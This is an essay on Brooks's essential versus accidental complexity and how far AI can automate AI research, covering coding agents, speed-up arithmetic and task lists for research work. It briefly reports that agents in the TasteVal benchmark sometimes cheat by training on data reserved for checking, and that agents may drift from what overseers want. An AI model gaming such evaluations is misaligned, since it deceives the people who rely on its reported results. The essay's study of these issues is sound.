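# Essential and Accidental Complexity in AI Research, and What Can Be Automated

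## Brooks's distinction and the limit it puts on better tools

The difficulty of building software can be divided into essential and accidental complexity. Essential complexity belongs to the problem itself and would remain even with perfect tools, while accidental complexity comes from the tools and processes people use, and better ones could remove it. Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who managed the development of IBM's System/360 mainframes, made this distinction in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) to explain why no single new tool was likely to make programmers ten times as productive.

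Forty years later, the same question has come up about AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces more capable or better-behaved AI systems. Much of that work is writing code, which AI systems now do well. How much this can speed up the research depends on what share of the work was writing code to begin with, and on whether AI systems can also take over the rest. Brooks's argument gives an exact way to relate that share to the possible speedup.

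### Essence and accident

The title refers to werewolves, which in legend only a silver bullet can kill. Brooks wrote that a software project can look innocent and then turn into a monster of missed schedules and blown budgets. Managers wanted a silver bullet that would bring software costs down as fast as hardware costs were falling. Brooks thought the comparison was unfair because hardware was the exception. Its price-performance had improved a millionfold in 30 years, which no other technology in history had done.

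Brooks took his two terms from Aristotle, for whom the essence of a thing is what it cannot lose without ceasing to be that thing, and an accident is a property it happens to have. In Brooks's usage, essential difficulties are inherent in the nature of software, while accidental difficulties accompany its production today but are not inherent. Some readers took "accidental" to mean "by chance", and Brooks (1995) explained in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* that he had meant something closer to "incidental".

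Brooks held that the essence of a program is "a construct of interlocking concepts": data sets, the relationships among data items, algorithms and function calls. The construct stays the same however it is represented. For example, a payroll program in COBOL and its rewrite in Java share the same tax rules and the same awkward exception for staff who change department mid-month. Brooks believed that the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing this construct. Writing it in a programming language and checking that the code matched it was easier. He called syntax errors "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems.

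Memory management is a standard example of accidental complexity. Some languages require the programmer to reserve and release memory by hand. James Bennett (2026) points out in *Let's talk about LLMs* that this isn't part of the programmer's actual problem, since plenty of other languages do it automatically.

Brooks gave four properties that make the essence of software hard, the first of which is complexity. No two parts of a program are alike, because a programmer who finds two similar parts merges them into one subroutine. A bigger program therefore has more distinct parts, and the interactions among them grow faster than the program's size. Physicists made progress for three centuries with simplified models that leave complexity out, but this method fails when the complexity is what one has to get right.

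A second property is conformity. Software has to fit interfaces that many people and institutions designed at different times for their own reasons, so much of what a programmer must master is arbitrary, and redesigning the software alone won't simplify it. A third is changeability. Software has to keep changing because users push a successful program into cases its designers never meant it for, and because the program usually outlives the machine it first ran on. Brooks's last property is invisibility. A program has several overlapping graphs (control flow, data flow, dependencies and others) but no natural picture like a building's floor plan, which makes it hard to think about alone and harder to discuss.

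Brooks found that the improvements that had helped programmers most had all reduced accidental complexity. High-level languages freed programmers from dealing with registers and bits, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing let programmers see results at once, whereas batch processing had made them wait so long that they forgot what they had been thinking. Cutting the delay much below 100 milliseconds brings no further benefit, because nobody notices the difference. Unified environments such as Unix made it easy to use programs together.

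From this, Brooks forecast that no single development in technology or management would by itself bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. People who quote the forecast often omit that it covered one development at a time and ran only to 1996. Brooks expected all the innovations then under way to yield a tenfold gain together, if people pursued them with discipline. The forecast rested on a claim with no time limit, that building software will always be hard if the conceptual work is the hard part.

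In the 1995 follow-up, Brooks reworded the distinction slightly, calling the essence the mental crafting of the conceptual construct and the accident the process of implementing it. The two wordings usually classify work the same way, but not always. For example, a designer may struggle with an idea only because the available notation is poor. That struggle is mental crafting, so the 1995 wording makes it essential, even though a better notation would end it. The 1986 wording is more useful for predictions about tools because it classifies work by whether it would remain with a perfect tool.

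### The arithmetic of the bound

The forecast rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Brooks wrote that the time a task takes is the sum, over its components, of how often each component occurs multiplied by how long it takes. Group the components into two piles, accidental and essential, and let the whole task take one unit of time. If the accidental pile takes a share p, the essential pile takes 1 − p. Now bring in a tool that does the accidental work s times faster and leaves the essential work alone. The accidental pile shrinks to p/s, the task takes (1 − p) + p/s, and the speed-up of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

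speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, p/s cannot fall below zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point about computers with many processors. Dan Luu's *Against essential and accidental complexity* identifies Brooks's reasoning as an instance of the law but rejects his premises. A tenfold gain requires 1 − p to be a tenth or less, which is why Brooks said that removing accidental work could yield an order-of-magnitude gain only if that work filled more than nine-tenths of all effort.

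| Share of work the tool speeds up (p) | Tool 2x faster | Tool 8x faster | Tool 100x faster | Work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.09x | 1.17x | 1.20x | 1.2x |
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.78x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 0.9 | 1.82x | 4.71x | 9.17x | 10x |

If half the work is accidental, a tool that does that half eight times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of about 1.8, and even a perfect tool would only double the speed. After that first improvement, accidental work fills just 11% of the remaining time, so a second eightfold improvement in the same work speeds up the whole by only another factor of 1.1. By the same formula, if high-level languages really did deliver a fivefold gain by removing accidental work, then such work must have filled at least 80% of programmers' time beforehand.

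The limit therefore depends on p, and Brooks had no measurement of it. In 1986 he wrote only that he believed the conceptual parts now took most of the time. In 1995 he put the accidental share at "about half or less", called this an opinion, and added that measurement could in principle settle the question. Nobody who had written to him or against him had put the share as high as nine-tenths. Measuring it would take some care, because debugging includes finding and fixing both conceptual flaws, such as a forgotten exception in the rules, and representational ones, such as a pointer mistake.

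In 1992 the computer scientist David Harel tried to refute the argument by imagining the essay written in 1952. Programmers then were struggling with small programs, he argued, and their productivity on such programs rose by an order of magnitude over the next 25 years, so a Brooks of 1952 would have been wrong. Brooks answered that nobody could have made the argument in 1952, because accidental difficulties plainly dominated the work at the time. He also denied that the programs were small, noting that about eight programmers had built the one that processed the 1950 census. Brooks's reply is fair, but it makes p depend on the date and the kind of work, so his estimate for commercial software in 1995 tells us little about p in another field or decade.

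The bound also assumes that the tool doesn't speed up the essential part. If it does, by a factor e, the gain becomes 1/((1 − p)/e + p/s). With p at 0.5 and s at 8, doubling the speed of the essential work raises the overall gain from 1.8x to 3.2x. Brooks knew this and spent the last part of his essay on ways to attack the essential part: buying software where possible, building quick prototypes to find out what the client wants, building a program up from a skeleton while keeping it running, and training great designers, whose work he thought was nearly ten times as good as the average designer's. Nine years later, he was annoyed that some readers thought he had said the essential part couldn't be improved.

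The formula also covers less than people sometimes assume, because it only compares the time the same task takes before and after an improvement. If code becomes so easy to produce that people build things they would never have attempted, the formula leaves out the value of that extra work.

### From expert systems to coding agents

In 1986 Brooks considered several possible remedies, including artificial intelligence, which he rejected. He followed David Parnas, another software engineer, in separating two meanings of the term. One was the use of computers for any problem that had previously required human intelligence. Brooks saw no technique common to such problems. In his view, speech recognition had little to do with image recognition, and he could not see how either would change programming, where the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

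The other meaning was a particular technique, the rule-based program or expert system, which combines a general inference engine with rules that its builders extract from human experts. Brooks described an adviser program that would suggest likely causes of a bug. He thought such tools could give beginners the benefit of the best programmers' experience, which he called "no small contribution". The obstacle was getting the rules, because this required an expert who could explain what he or she did and why.

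A third candidate, "automatic programming," is closer to what programmers use now. It meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. Parnas had called the phrase a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers then had, because in most cases the user must still specify the method of solution. Brooks granted exceptions, such as sorting and some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and there are explicit rules for choosing from a library of known methods. He found it hard even to imagine how this could extend to ordinary software.

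It has since extended a long way. A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including code) that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) reports that by February 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic could write, test and debug code with minimal human intervention.

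Brooker (2026), in *What's Easy Now?*, compares coding agents to electrical circuits that use feedback to get accurate output from poor components. With earlier assistants, the programmer had to build and test the proposed code and report any errors back. An agent does these steps itself. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, infers that in the long run agents will find tasks easy where accurate feedback is available and hard where it is not. They already do well at making programs faster, where benchmarks exist, and poorly at architecture, where people tend to know a good answer only when they see it. This division differs from Brooks's, since a storage engine with a precise specification may be conceptually difficult and still suit an agent better than a website that has to please human users.

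Most writers who have reread Brooks with coding agents in mind think the agents mainly remove accidental complexity. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (May 2026) is a typical study. It classes boilerplate, translation, scaffolding and some debugging as work AI can automate, and understanding users' needs and designing abstractions as work it can't. Wes McKinney, a software engineer who by his own account basically no longer writes code by hand, calls coding agents probably the most powerful tool ever made against accidental complexity. He finds that design work remains, and that it often has no precedent for a model to match.

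McKinney adds that agents produce accidental complexity of their own, which Brooks did not foresee. They write defensive code nobody needs and propose elaborate solutions to simple problems. As two of his projects neared 100,000 lines, the agents began to struggle with what earlier agents had written. Cleaning up this complexity adds a term to the denominator of the formula. If the cleanup takes a tenth of the original time, the gain drops from 1.8x to about 1.5x. His evidence is his own projects and his colleagues' experience, and he acknowledges that these problems may seem quaint in two years.

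Bennett applies this arithmetic to a suggestion from an earlier book by Brooks, that five-sixths of a software schedule goes on things other than coding. Instant coding would then speed up the whole schedule by at most 1.2x. Bennett also takes an example from the chief executive of Tailscale, a networking company, in which an AI model writes in 3 minutes what would have taken a person 30, and the code then waits 5 hours for a reviewer. The whole job goes from 330 minutes to 303, a speedup of 9%. Bennett doubts that removing all the remaining accidental complexity in mature areas of programming would even double productivity. But he builds database-backed web applications, where tools have generated the skeleton of a program for twenty years, so his p is probably lower than most people's.

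In *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding*, Graham Lee (2025) comes closest to saying that the essential part is now in reach. Lee accepts that a language model doesn't change what a problem essentially requires, but observes that the tools make it very fast to discover what it requires, usually by producing the wrong program. The user realises that an instruction was missing and tries again within minutes, whereas a prototype used to take two weeks. Brooks himself recommended rapid prototyping, and language models make it faster. This means that s and e are not independent. Brooks held that clients cannot fully specify a system until they have tried some versions of it. If so, a tool that only writes code quickly will still shorten the conceptual work.

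Some programmers go further and credit the models with part of the conceptual work, since an agent can also look up prior solutions and compare designs. Whether they are right depends on what AI can do at a given date, which is a separate question from Brooks's about which complexity is essential. Remaining human work, meaning tasks that people still do because current AI does them badly or not at all, need not be essential complexity. *No AI Silver Bullet* (2025) conflates the two when it classes complex conceptual structures as essential and then argues that language models cannot build them without close guidance. The second claim describes the models of 2025, so it could become outdated even if the classification stays true for decades.

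### The stages of an AI research project

Brooks wrote about software that people order and use. An AI research project also involves software, but its product is a finding. Researchers work with machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers that nobody sets by hand. A training run sets these numbers by repeatedly showing the model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers slightly. The work runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and researchers measure the computing time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. To see how good the resulting model is, they score it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers.

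Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the development cycle as starting with research questions and experimental designs and moving on to implementing, testing and refining new systems. In more detail, a researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it on GPUs, interprets the results, decides what to do next and reports the findings.

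In an invented example, a small team wonders whether a language model learns arithmetic better when its training text goes from easy to hard. Their choice of question is already a bet that the answer is worth having. Their design is to train pairs of models that differ only in the order of the text. They use three model sizes, in case the effect depends on size, and repeat everything three times, because runs with identical settings but different random starting points give slightly different scores. This makes 18 runs in total.

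Next they write the code that sorts the text, feeds it to the model and scores the answers. A bug in this code can go unnoticed. If the loading program reshuffles the sorted text, every run still finishes normally, but the experiment compares two identical treatments. They then start the 18 runs. Each run uses 8 GPUs for 10 hours, which makes 1,440 GPU-hours in total, so a team with 16 GPUs waits almost four days.

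Suppose the sorted text helps the smallest models by three points and the largest not at all. The benefit may fade with size, or three points may be within the ordinary variation between runs. Some benchmark questions may also appear in the easy text, which the small models saw first. Interpreting the result means working out which of these explanations is likely, and the team uses that to decide whether to repeat the small runs, pay for a larger one, or drop the idea. The report has to give enough detail for someone else to check the work. In practice, a team repeats most of this cycle several times before it has anything to report.

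Suppose one pass takes 20 days, including 8 days of writing code and 4 days of waiting for runs. A coding agent that writes the code eight times faster cuts the pass to 13 days, a speed-up of about 1.5. Instant code would raise that to about 1.7. Neither shortens the four days of waiting. Brooks listed lack of machine time among the accidental difficulties that earlier progress had removed, which made sense when programmers were queuing to compile a payroll system. In AI research, the machine time is the experiment itself, so it is less clear whether the waiting is accidental or essential.

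## What counts as essential when a machine does the research

When people call a research task essential, they may mean, as Brooks did, that it is inherent in the problem. They may also mean that it needs human judgment or that AI can't do it yet, which are both claims about who does the work. Any one of these can be true of a task without the others.

Discussions of coding agents often conflate essential work with work that needs a human. Burk's *Coding Agents Are the Cure against Accidental Complexity* equates essential complexity with the interesting problems that call for the developer's own creativity, judgment and taste. By that definition, a task would stop being essential once a machine learned to do it.

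### Three separate claims

Essential work can be automated. Choosing a good move is the whole difficulty of chess, and a better board or clock does not make it easier, yet computers do it better than any person.

People can also be left with work that has nothing to do with the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a benchmark in which one AI model designs machine-learning experiments and a coding agent runs them. Some of the resulting submissions involve cheating, most often training on data that the rules reserve for checking. An AI auditor flags suspicious cases, and Jaffe and Sherburn then confirm each one by hand. Catching cheating is accidental work, because perfectly reliable agents wouldn't cheat, but people still do part of it.

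A need for human judgment can be accidental too. Suppose a company requires a director to sign for any training run above a certain cost. This requirement comes from the company's procedures, and nobody learns anything about the research question from the signature. Yet no machine, however capable, can sign in the director's place, because the purpose is to make a person answerable for the money.

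Many claims that a task needs human judgment just mean that people currently judge better than models do, and they go out of date when the models improve. Two other reasons for needing a person don't depend on who is more skilled. Somebody may have to answer for the decision, as with the signature, or the decision may be about what people want. A model can work out what it would cost to serve Zulu speakers as well as German speakers, and it can guess what its owners would prefer, but the right answer is whichever one they actually prefer.

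### Removing a step and performing it

Suppose a programmer has to search log files that forty programs write in forty formats. If the company makes all the programs use one format, the parsing step disappears. If it hands the files to a coding agent instead, the programmer no longer has to do the parsing, but the agent does.

Accidental work such as parsing can be eliminated or handed to a machine, but essential work can only be handed over, because something has to do it. Duncan (2026), in *Essential Complexity*, gives distributed consensus as an example of a domain that stays hard under any choice of framework. Several computers have to agree even though some of them may fail. An agent that designs a consensus protocol has to deal with the same failures as a human designer.

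CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes a split between observers who expect fully automated AI R&D and those who see the use of AI in research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools". Both descriptions can be true of the same model, depending on what people ask it to do. On a programming blog, ezyang (2026) advises people who want to understand every line of their code to treat the AI as a very fast typist rather than an autonomous teammate. A model used that way affects only accidental work, but one given a research question and a week to work on it also does conceptual work.

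Brooks's bound applies to an AI that only writes code, because it assumes that tools don't change how long the essential work takes. Instant code would cut the 20-day research project to 12 days, 4 of them spent waiting for runs and 8 spent choosing, designing, interpreting and reporting. Suppose an agent also did those 8 days of work in one day. The agent would be doing the same conceptual work that people did before, but the project would take 5 days instead of 20, a fourfold speed-up, and 4 of the 5 days would be spent waiting.

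Performing a step creates checking work that removing the step avoids. Programmers rarely check how a compiler assigns registers, but when an agent chooses an experiment, someone or something has to find out whether the choice was a poor one.

### Whether the line moves with technology

Dan Luu, a programmer, argues for abandoning the distinction in *Against essential and accidental complexity*. Luu says that technology keeps turning complexity that seemed essential into accidental complexity, so nobody can tell at any given time how much accidental complexity remains.

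In one of Luu's examples, the job was to collect roughly a terabyte of logs and classify the lines. With a modern language and free libraries, the parsing took a few minutes. Luu thinks it would have taken an hour in 1986, with luck, because there was no library to download. Even the modern version was nearly all accidental complexity. With a more uniform log format, an ordinary search command would have been enough, and the job would have been trivial if the data had already been in the company's metrics system.

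Another example is a query on about 100 petabytes of performance data, which used about a year of processor time and finished in minutes. Luu calculates that in 1986 a single query would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and by one count the manufacturer made only 27. No consumer software company would have thought of the task then, so no estimate made in 1986 could have included its accidental difficulties. Luu finds it unbelievable that more than 1% of the complexity in this work was essential.

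Luu also points to large projects in the decade or so after Brooks's essay. About 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers worked on Windows 2000, and on a good day they could merge 100 changes. Their version control system had no branches, so they copied the whole source tree and merged the copies by hand. In 1995 Brooks doubted that building a large program every day was worth the effort. Companies founded soon afterwards built their programs continuously, and Luu estimates that continuous builds alone at least double productivity compared with weekly builds.

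Part of the objection is that Brooks's classification is inconsistent. He counted buying software as an attack on essential complexity and better languages as an attack on accidental complexity. But a programmer can get a pattern-matching library separately or as part of a language, so the same code would reduce essential complexity in the first case and accidental complexity in the second.

Luu's view of AI has held up better than Brooks's. Brooks dismissed the field partly because the techniques for recognising speech and images seemed to have little in common, but neural networks later did both. Luu wrote in 2020 that a greatly improved GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, might well make programmers more productive. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu now reports using coding agents heavily, even though they do things that would get a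 person fired on the spot.

The best reply is that most of these examples show how badly Brooks underestimated the accidental share. If only 1% of a task is essential, the limit on the speed-up is 100x instead of 2x, but there is still a limit and the division still makes sense. *How does software development relate to reality?* (2020) writes this as *c = E + a*, where *E* is essential complexity, and the total *c* and the accidental part *a* can vary. Luu's examples show a steep fall in *a*. An earlier post on the same blog, *Yes silver bullet* (2019), accepts, despite its title, that software has an inherent complexity that no invention is likely to remove.

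E is constant only once somebody has stated the problem, though. Bennett called memory management accidental, while Duncan lists memory-safe systems programming among the domains whose essential complexity is real. Both are right, because memory management is a nuisance to someone building an online shop but the problem itself for someone writing a new language's memory manager. Luu quotes the programmer Michael Feathers as saying that one person's essential complexity is another's accidental complexity, and takes this as a sign of confusion. We would also expect it if what is essential depends on the problem. Similarly, matching patterns is essential to writing the pattern-matching library but accidental to finding failed requests in a log.

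Much of Luu's argument is compatible with this reply. A bound on a known task doesn't cover tasks that nobody has thought of, and most stated problems are only means to something else. Nobody wants parsed logs for their own sake. Similarly, AI researchers filter training data to get a better model, and if someone invented a training method that worked equally well with junk in the data, the filtering would turn out to have been accidental to that wider goal. Work can therefore be called essential or accidental only relative to a stated problem, and the share of each measured for one kind of research in one year may be wrong for another kind or year.

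### Testing dependence by removing the people

The work that still requires humans changes with every new model, so it needs repeated measurement. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra counts AI R&D as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and see its progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold fairly arbitrary.

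In every major sector so far, taking away the people would reduce output by 100%. In farming, for example, tractors and harvesters don't work by themselves. Taking away the machines instead would reduce yields by well over 90%, Cotra guesses. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

In Cotra's terms, AI systems reach adequacy when they can make any progress at all without people. They reach parity when losing them would slow the work more than losing the people would. They reach supremacy when removing the people would increase output, as is already true in chess if the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar. Her standard for full automation lies somewhat beyond parity.

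In April 2026, Cotra thought AI R&D hadn't reached adequacy. She expected that large teams of agents working without humans would get badly stuck, and that progress would stop within weeks. But she wrote that she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it already had reached adequacy. A company has no reason to hand its research to agents that can only just manage it, so AI R&D could reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

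The output lost by removing people can differ from their share of the working time, which is what Brooks's bound uses. Suppose agents do 99% of the hours, while one researcher spends an hour a week deciding which result to build on. If the agents make no progress without that hour, removing the researcher loses all the output. The loss also depends on how long the people stay away, because agents might continue for a while with plans that people had left them. Cotra measures progress on benchmarks, so a company could pass her test even if its systems drifted away from what anyone wanted. The test would then miss the loss of human judgment about goals.

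### Lists of research tasks

Removing everyone at once gives one number for a whole company and doesn't show which tasks depend on people. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposes a list of tasks that would show this. O\*NET is a US government database of the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Its closest entry to an AI researcher includes tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which is too broad to show what has changed.

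Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled over sixty tasks for Epoch AI in June 2026. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry, gives the six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has subcategories. "Run", for example, covers watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping the service that users see stable. Denain, Kwon and Ho rated every task by how much they thought current AI automated it:

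| Rating | What AI does in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

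On this scale, the coding agent in *TasteVal* would probably earn at least a 4 for implementing small experiments.

These ratings measure how much human work remains, and the boundaries between tasks also reflect it. The three authors split a task in two when they thought AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times, so a new model could give them reason to redraw the list even if the research problems stayed the same.

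They describe the ratings as quite subjective and expect that they missed some tasks. The list appeared in a newsletter that, as Epoch AI notes, gives only its authors' views. More fundamentally, the list describes how people do AI research. Some tasks may exist only because people do the research, and future AI systems might make progress in ways so different that a list of human tasks would miss them. It is also unclear which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing speed-up in which AI improves AI.

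A good deal of human work remains even with much newer models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability.

A forerunner of the list came from Owen (2024), who interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* about their work and what AI might take over. Most said that planning and forming hypotheses took little time but largely determined whether a project was worth doing. Engineering and debugging took far longer. One participant thought that an agent able to implement well-defined experiments would take over work that fills 60% of their time, while another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

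All eight of Owen's participants expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two predicted that by 2029 agents would implement experiments from plain-language descriptions. The coding agent in *TasteVal* was doing this by 2026, at least for experiments small enough for one GPU. In the same benchmark, the best model also beat the human experts at designing and interpreting experiments. The participants were right that implementation would be automated first, but they underestimated how soon automation of the other tasks would begin. They expected people to keep doing the analysis because of limitations in the models of 2024, such as unreliability and shallow reasoning.

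### A data-selection project, step by step

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks in their benchmark secret, but they print the instructions for one they didn't use. The researcher has to choose the training text for a small language model from a pool of about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), taken from raw web pages in nine languages. The pool includes news articles and encyclopedia entries, but also menus, cookie notices, spam and machine translations. The model trains on only 500 million tokens. The researcher can delete parts of a page or use a page several times, but can't add new text.

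The score is the model's average loss on clean text in the nine languages. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Every language counts equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu. Nobody may change more than a few settings in the training program, and the computing budget is 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

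The appendix also contains a possible first experiment, meant as a baseline for later ones. It gives each language about 55.5 million tokens and takes pages in the order they come, with no filtering. There is far too little Zulu text to fill its share, so the experiment's description specifies repeating it, for more than four passes in total. A coding agent then writes the selection code, starts the training and reports nine losses. It isn't allowed to draw conclusions or try its own variants. If the description leaves out something important, the agent has to stop and report what is missing.

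| Step | Belongs to the problem? | Needs a person's judgment? | Do people still do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that all nine languages count equally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find out what kinds of text the pool contains | Yes | No | No |
| Choose each language's share and the filters | Yes | No | No |
| Write the selection code | No | No | No |
| Run the training | Partly | No | No |
| Interpret the nine losses | Yes | No | No |
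| Catch submissions that cheat | No | No | Partly |

The last column is based on the benchmark, where AI models did the research on eight other tasks. A person has to choose equal weighting because that choice determines whom the trained model is for. Dividing up the 500 million tokens is just as much a part of the problem, because a fifth pass through the Zulu text uses tokens that could have gone to new Turkish or German text, and better software won't remove that trade-off. But an AI model can decide how to divide them. The models in the benchmark also interpreted their own results, although Jaffe and Sherburn found them worse than experts at telling real improvements from random variation.

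### Hard cases

Some tasks are harder to label as essential or accidental. The first experiment mixes the languages by shuffling the pages, because the training program reads them in the order it gets them. If the agent's code leaves out the shuffle, the model trains on all the German, then all the Indonesian, and so on, and the run finishes without an error message. This bug is accidental, because the idea was right and only the code was wrong.

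Finding the bug still takes some understanding of the experiment. At the default settings, training takes about 3,800 steps, or roughly 420 per language. The agent records the loss every 50 steps, so the loss curve would probably jump about every eight or nine readings. A researcher who had thought about how the curve should look would see that something was wrong. One of Owen's participants said help with silent bugs would be far more useful than help with explicit errors. A perfect tool would prevent such bugs, but until one exists, people or models need to understand the essential problem to find them.

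Tuning hyperparameters, the settings that control a training run, is accidental in the data-selection task. The research question is which text to use, and it would stay the same if someone invented a training method with no learning rate, the hyperparameter that sets how far each step adjusts the model. For a researcher who studies training methods, the learning rate may be the question itself. Owen notes that software was already doing much of this tuning before coding agents arrived. But the best learning rate may differ between two selections of text, so comparing them at the default setting can favour the wrong one. Deciding how to make the comparison fair is part of designing the experiment.

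A model that builds its own metric must both create a test set and make sure it predicts the real score. Jaffe and Sherburn reran four of their tasks without telling the models how the results were scored. The models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0, an Anthropic model, often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. This difficulty was artificial, because Jaffe and Sherburn had the metric and could have given it to the models.

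In frontier research, usually nobody has such a metric. A company that wants a more helpful model must first decide what counts as helpful, and people have to make that decision because it depends on what they want. Researchers must then find something measurable that tracks helpfulness. This step is also part of the essential complexity, but a model can attempt it.

Epoch AI gives the memo summarizing a project's findings as an example of a task that AI systems might not need if they have other ways to communicate. Memos are accidental complexity because they exist to pass findings from one person to another. If people left the research process, AI might never take over memo writing, because nobody would need memos. A count of automated tasks would then list memo writing as not automated, even though it no longer needed to be done.

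But agents have their own communication problems. In *TasteVal*, the model that designs the experiments can have at most 200,000 tokens in context, so it needs notes. It also gets its results from the coding agent's reports. As long as people decide whether to act on a finding, somebody has to explain it to them.

### Two oracles

Two imaginary machines help explain the "partly" for running the training. The first, a coding oracle, would instantly turn any description of an experiment into perfect code. The second, an outcome oracle, would give the result of any experiment without anyone running it.

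In the data-selection project, the coding oracle would save all the time spent writing and fixing code, but the training would still take its 40 GPU-hours. Runs in *TasteVal* can last up to 120 hours in total, so if a run used both budgets in full, the oracle could make it at most three times faster. *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into the number of experiments, how much the researcher learns from each, and how well the researcher chooses them. A coding oracle directly improves only the number of experiments.

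The oracle would also need an exact description, and researchers often work out the details while writing the code. One of Owen's participants argued that when nobody has done something before, writing it out and seeing all the decisions it involves is part of doing good research. Even for the simple first experiment, researchers had to decide what to do when a language runs out of text, which pages to take and how to count tokens. Someone would still have to make these decisions even if the coding took no time, because code that perfectly implements a careless description would run the wrong experiment.

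Finding out facts that nobody knows, such as how nine languages compete for capacity in a small model, is essential to research. A perfect tool in Brooks's sense only expresses ideas that its user already has, so it doesn't supply these facts. An outcome oracle would end the waiting by supplying them, which doesn't make the waiting accidental. The number of GPU-hours needed is partly accidental, however, because a smaller run or a good prediction may give the same information.

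Models can already make some of these predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 completed experiments and asked them to predict the scores. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

Researchers choose experiments carefully because each one takes time and computing. If the oracle gave them every outcome without either, much of that skill would lose its value. A simple program could consider the pages one at a time and keep each one that lowered the loss. It couldn't consider every combination, since even 300 pages allow 2^300 selections, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it would still need ideas about where to look. Choosing a good problem would matter as much as before, because the oracle would also give accurate answers about worthless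 experiments. People would still have to decide whether Zulu should count as much as Mandarin.

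## Implementation: the work coding agents already do

Implementation means turning a described experiment into working code and a completed run. Most of its difficulty is accidental, and leading AI companies now leave much of the work to coding agents. At Anthropic, agents write most of the code, and engineers produce several times as much as before. Research has sped up much less, partly because thinking and waiting for experiments also take time, and partly because agents create new work.

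### From a description to a finished run

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a harness, that connects the model to a computer. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or a request for help.

In the invented experiment on whether a language model learns arithmetic better when its training text goes from easy to hard, the researcher describes the comparison, the three model sizes and the 18 runs to the agent. The agent first looks through the team's code to find out how it loads text and starts training. It then sets up the environment, meaning the software packages and drivers the code needs, each in the right version. Code that worked last month may fail today because one package has changed,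 and fixing it does not help answer the research question.

Next the agent writes the script that sorts the text, along with boilerplate such as settings files for the 18 runs and code that saves each model at intervals in case of a crash. It tests all this on a tiny model for a few minutes. When the test crashes, it reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. A careful agent also prints the first few hundred examples that reach the model and checks that they are easy, in case the loading program has reshuffled the text.

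The agent then submits the runs, two at a time. While they run, it watches the loss, restarts any run that crashes because a GPU failed, and stops any run whose loss spikes. Finally, it collects the scores, plots them and writes a report. This could save the researcher most of the eight days of coding, but the researcher would still wait just as long for the runs to finish.

Reproducing someone else's experiment is almost all implementation, because the original researchers have already chosen the question and the design. CORE-Bench, a benchmark, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results given its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

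Agents can also debug systems that are already running. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

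OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change in who fixes broken experiments. Attendance at several teams' office hours for researchers who needed help fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by the categories in Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January 2026 the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than a program, so planning would look small even if agents did all of it.

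### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

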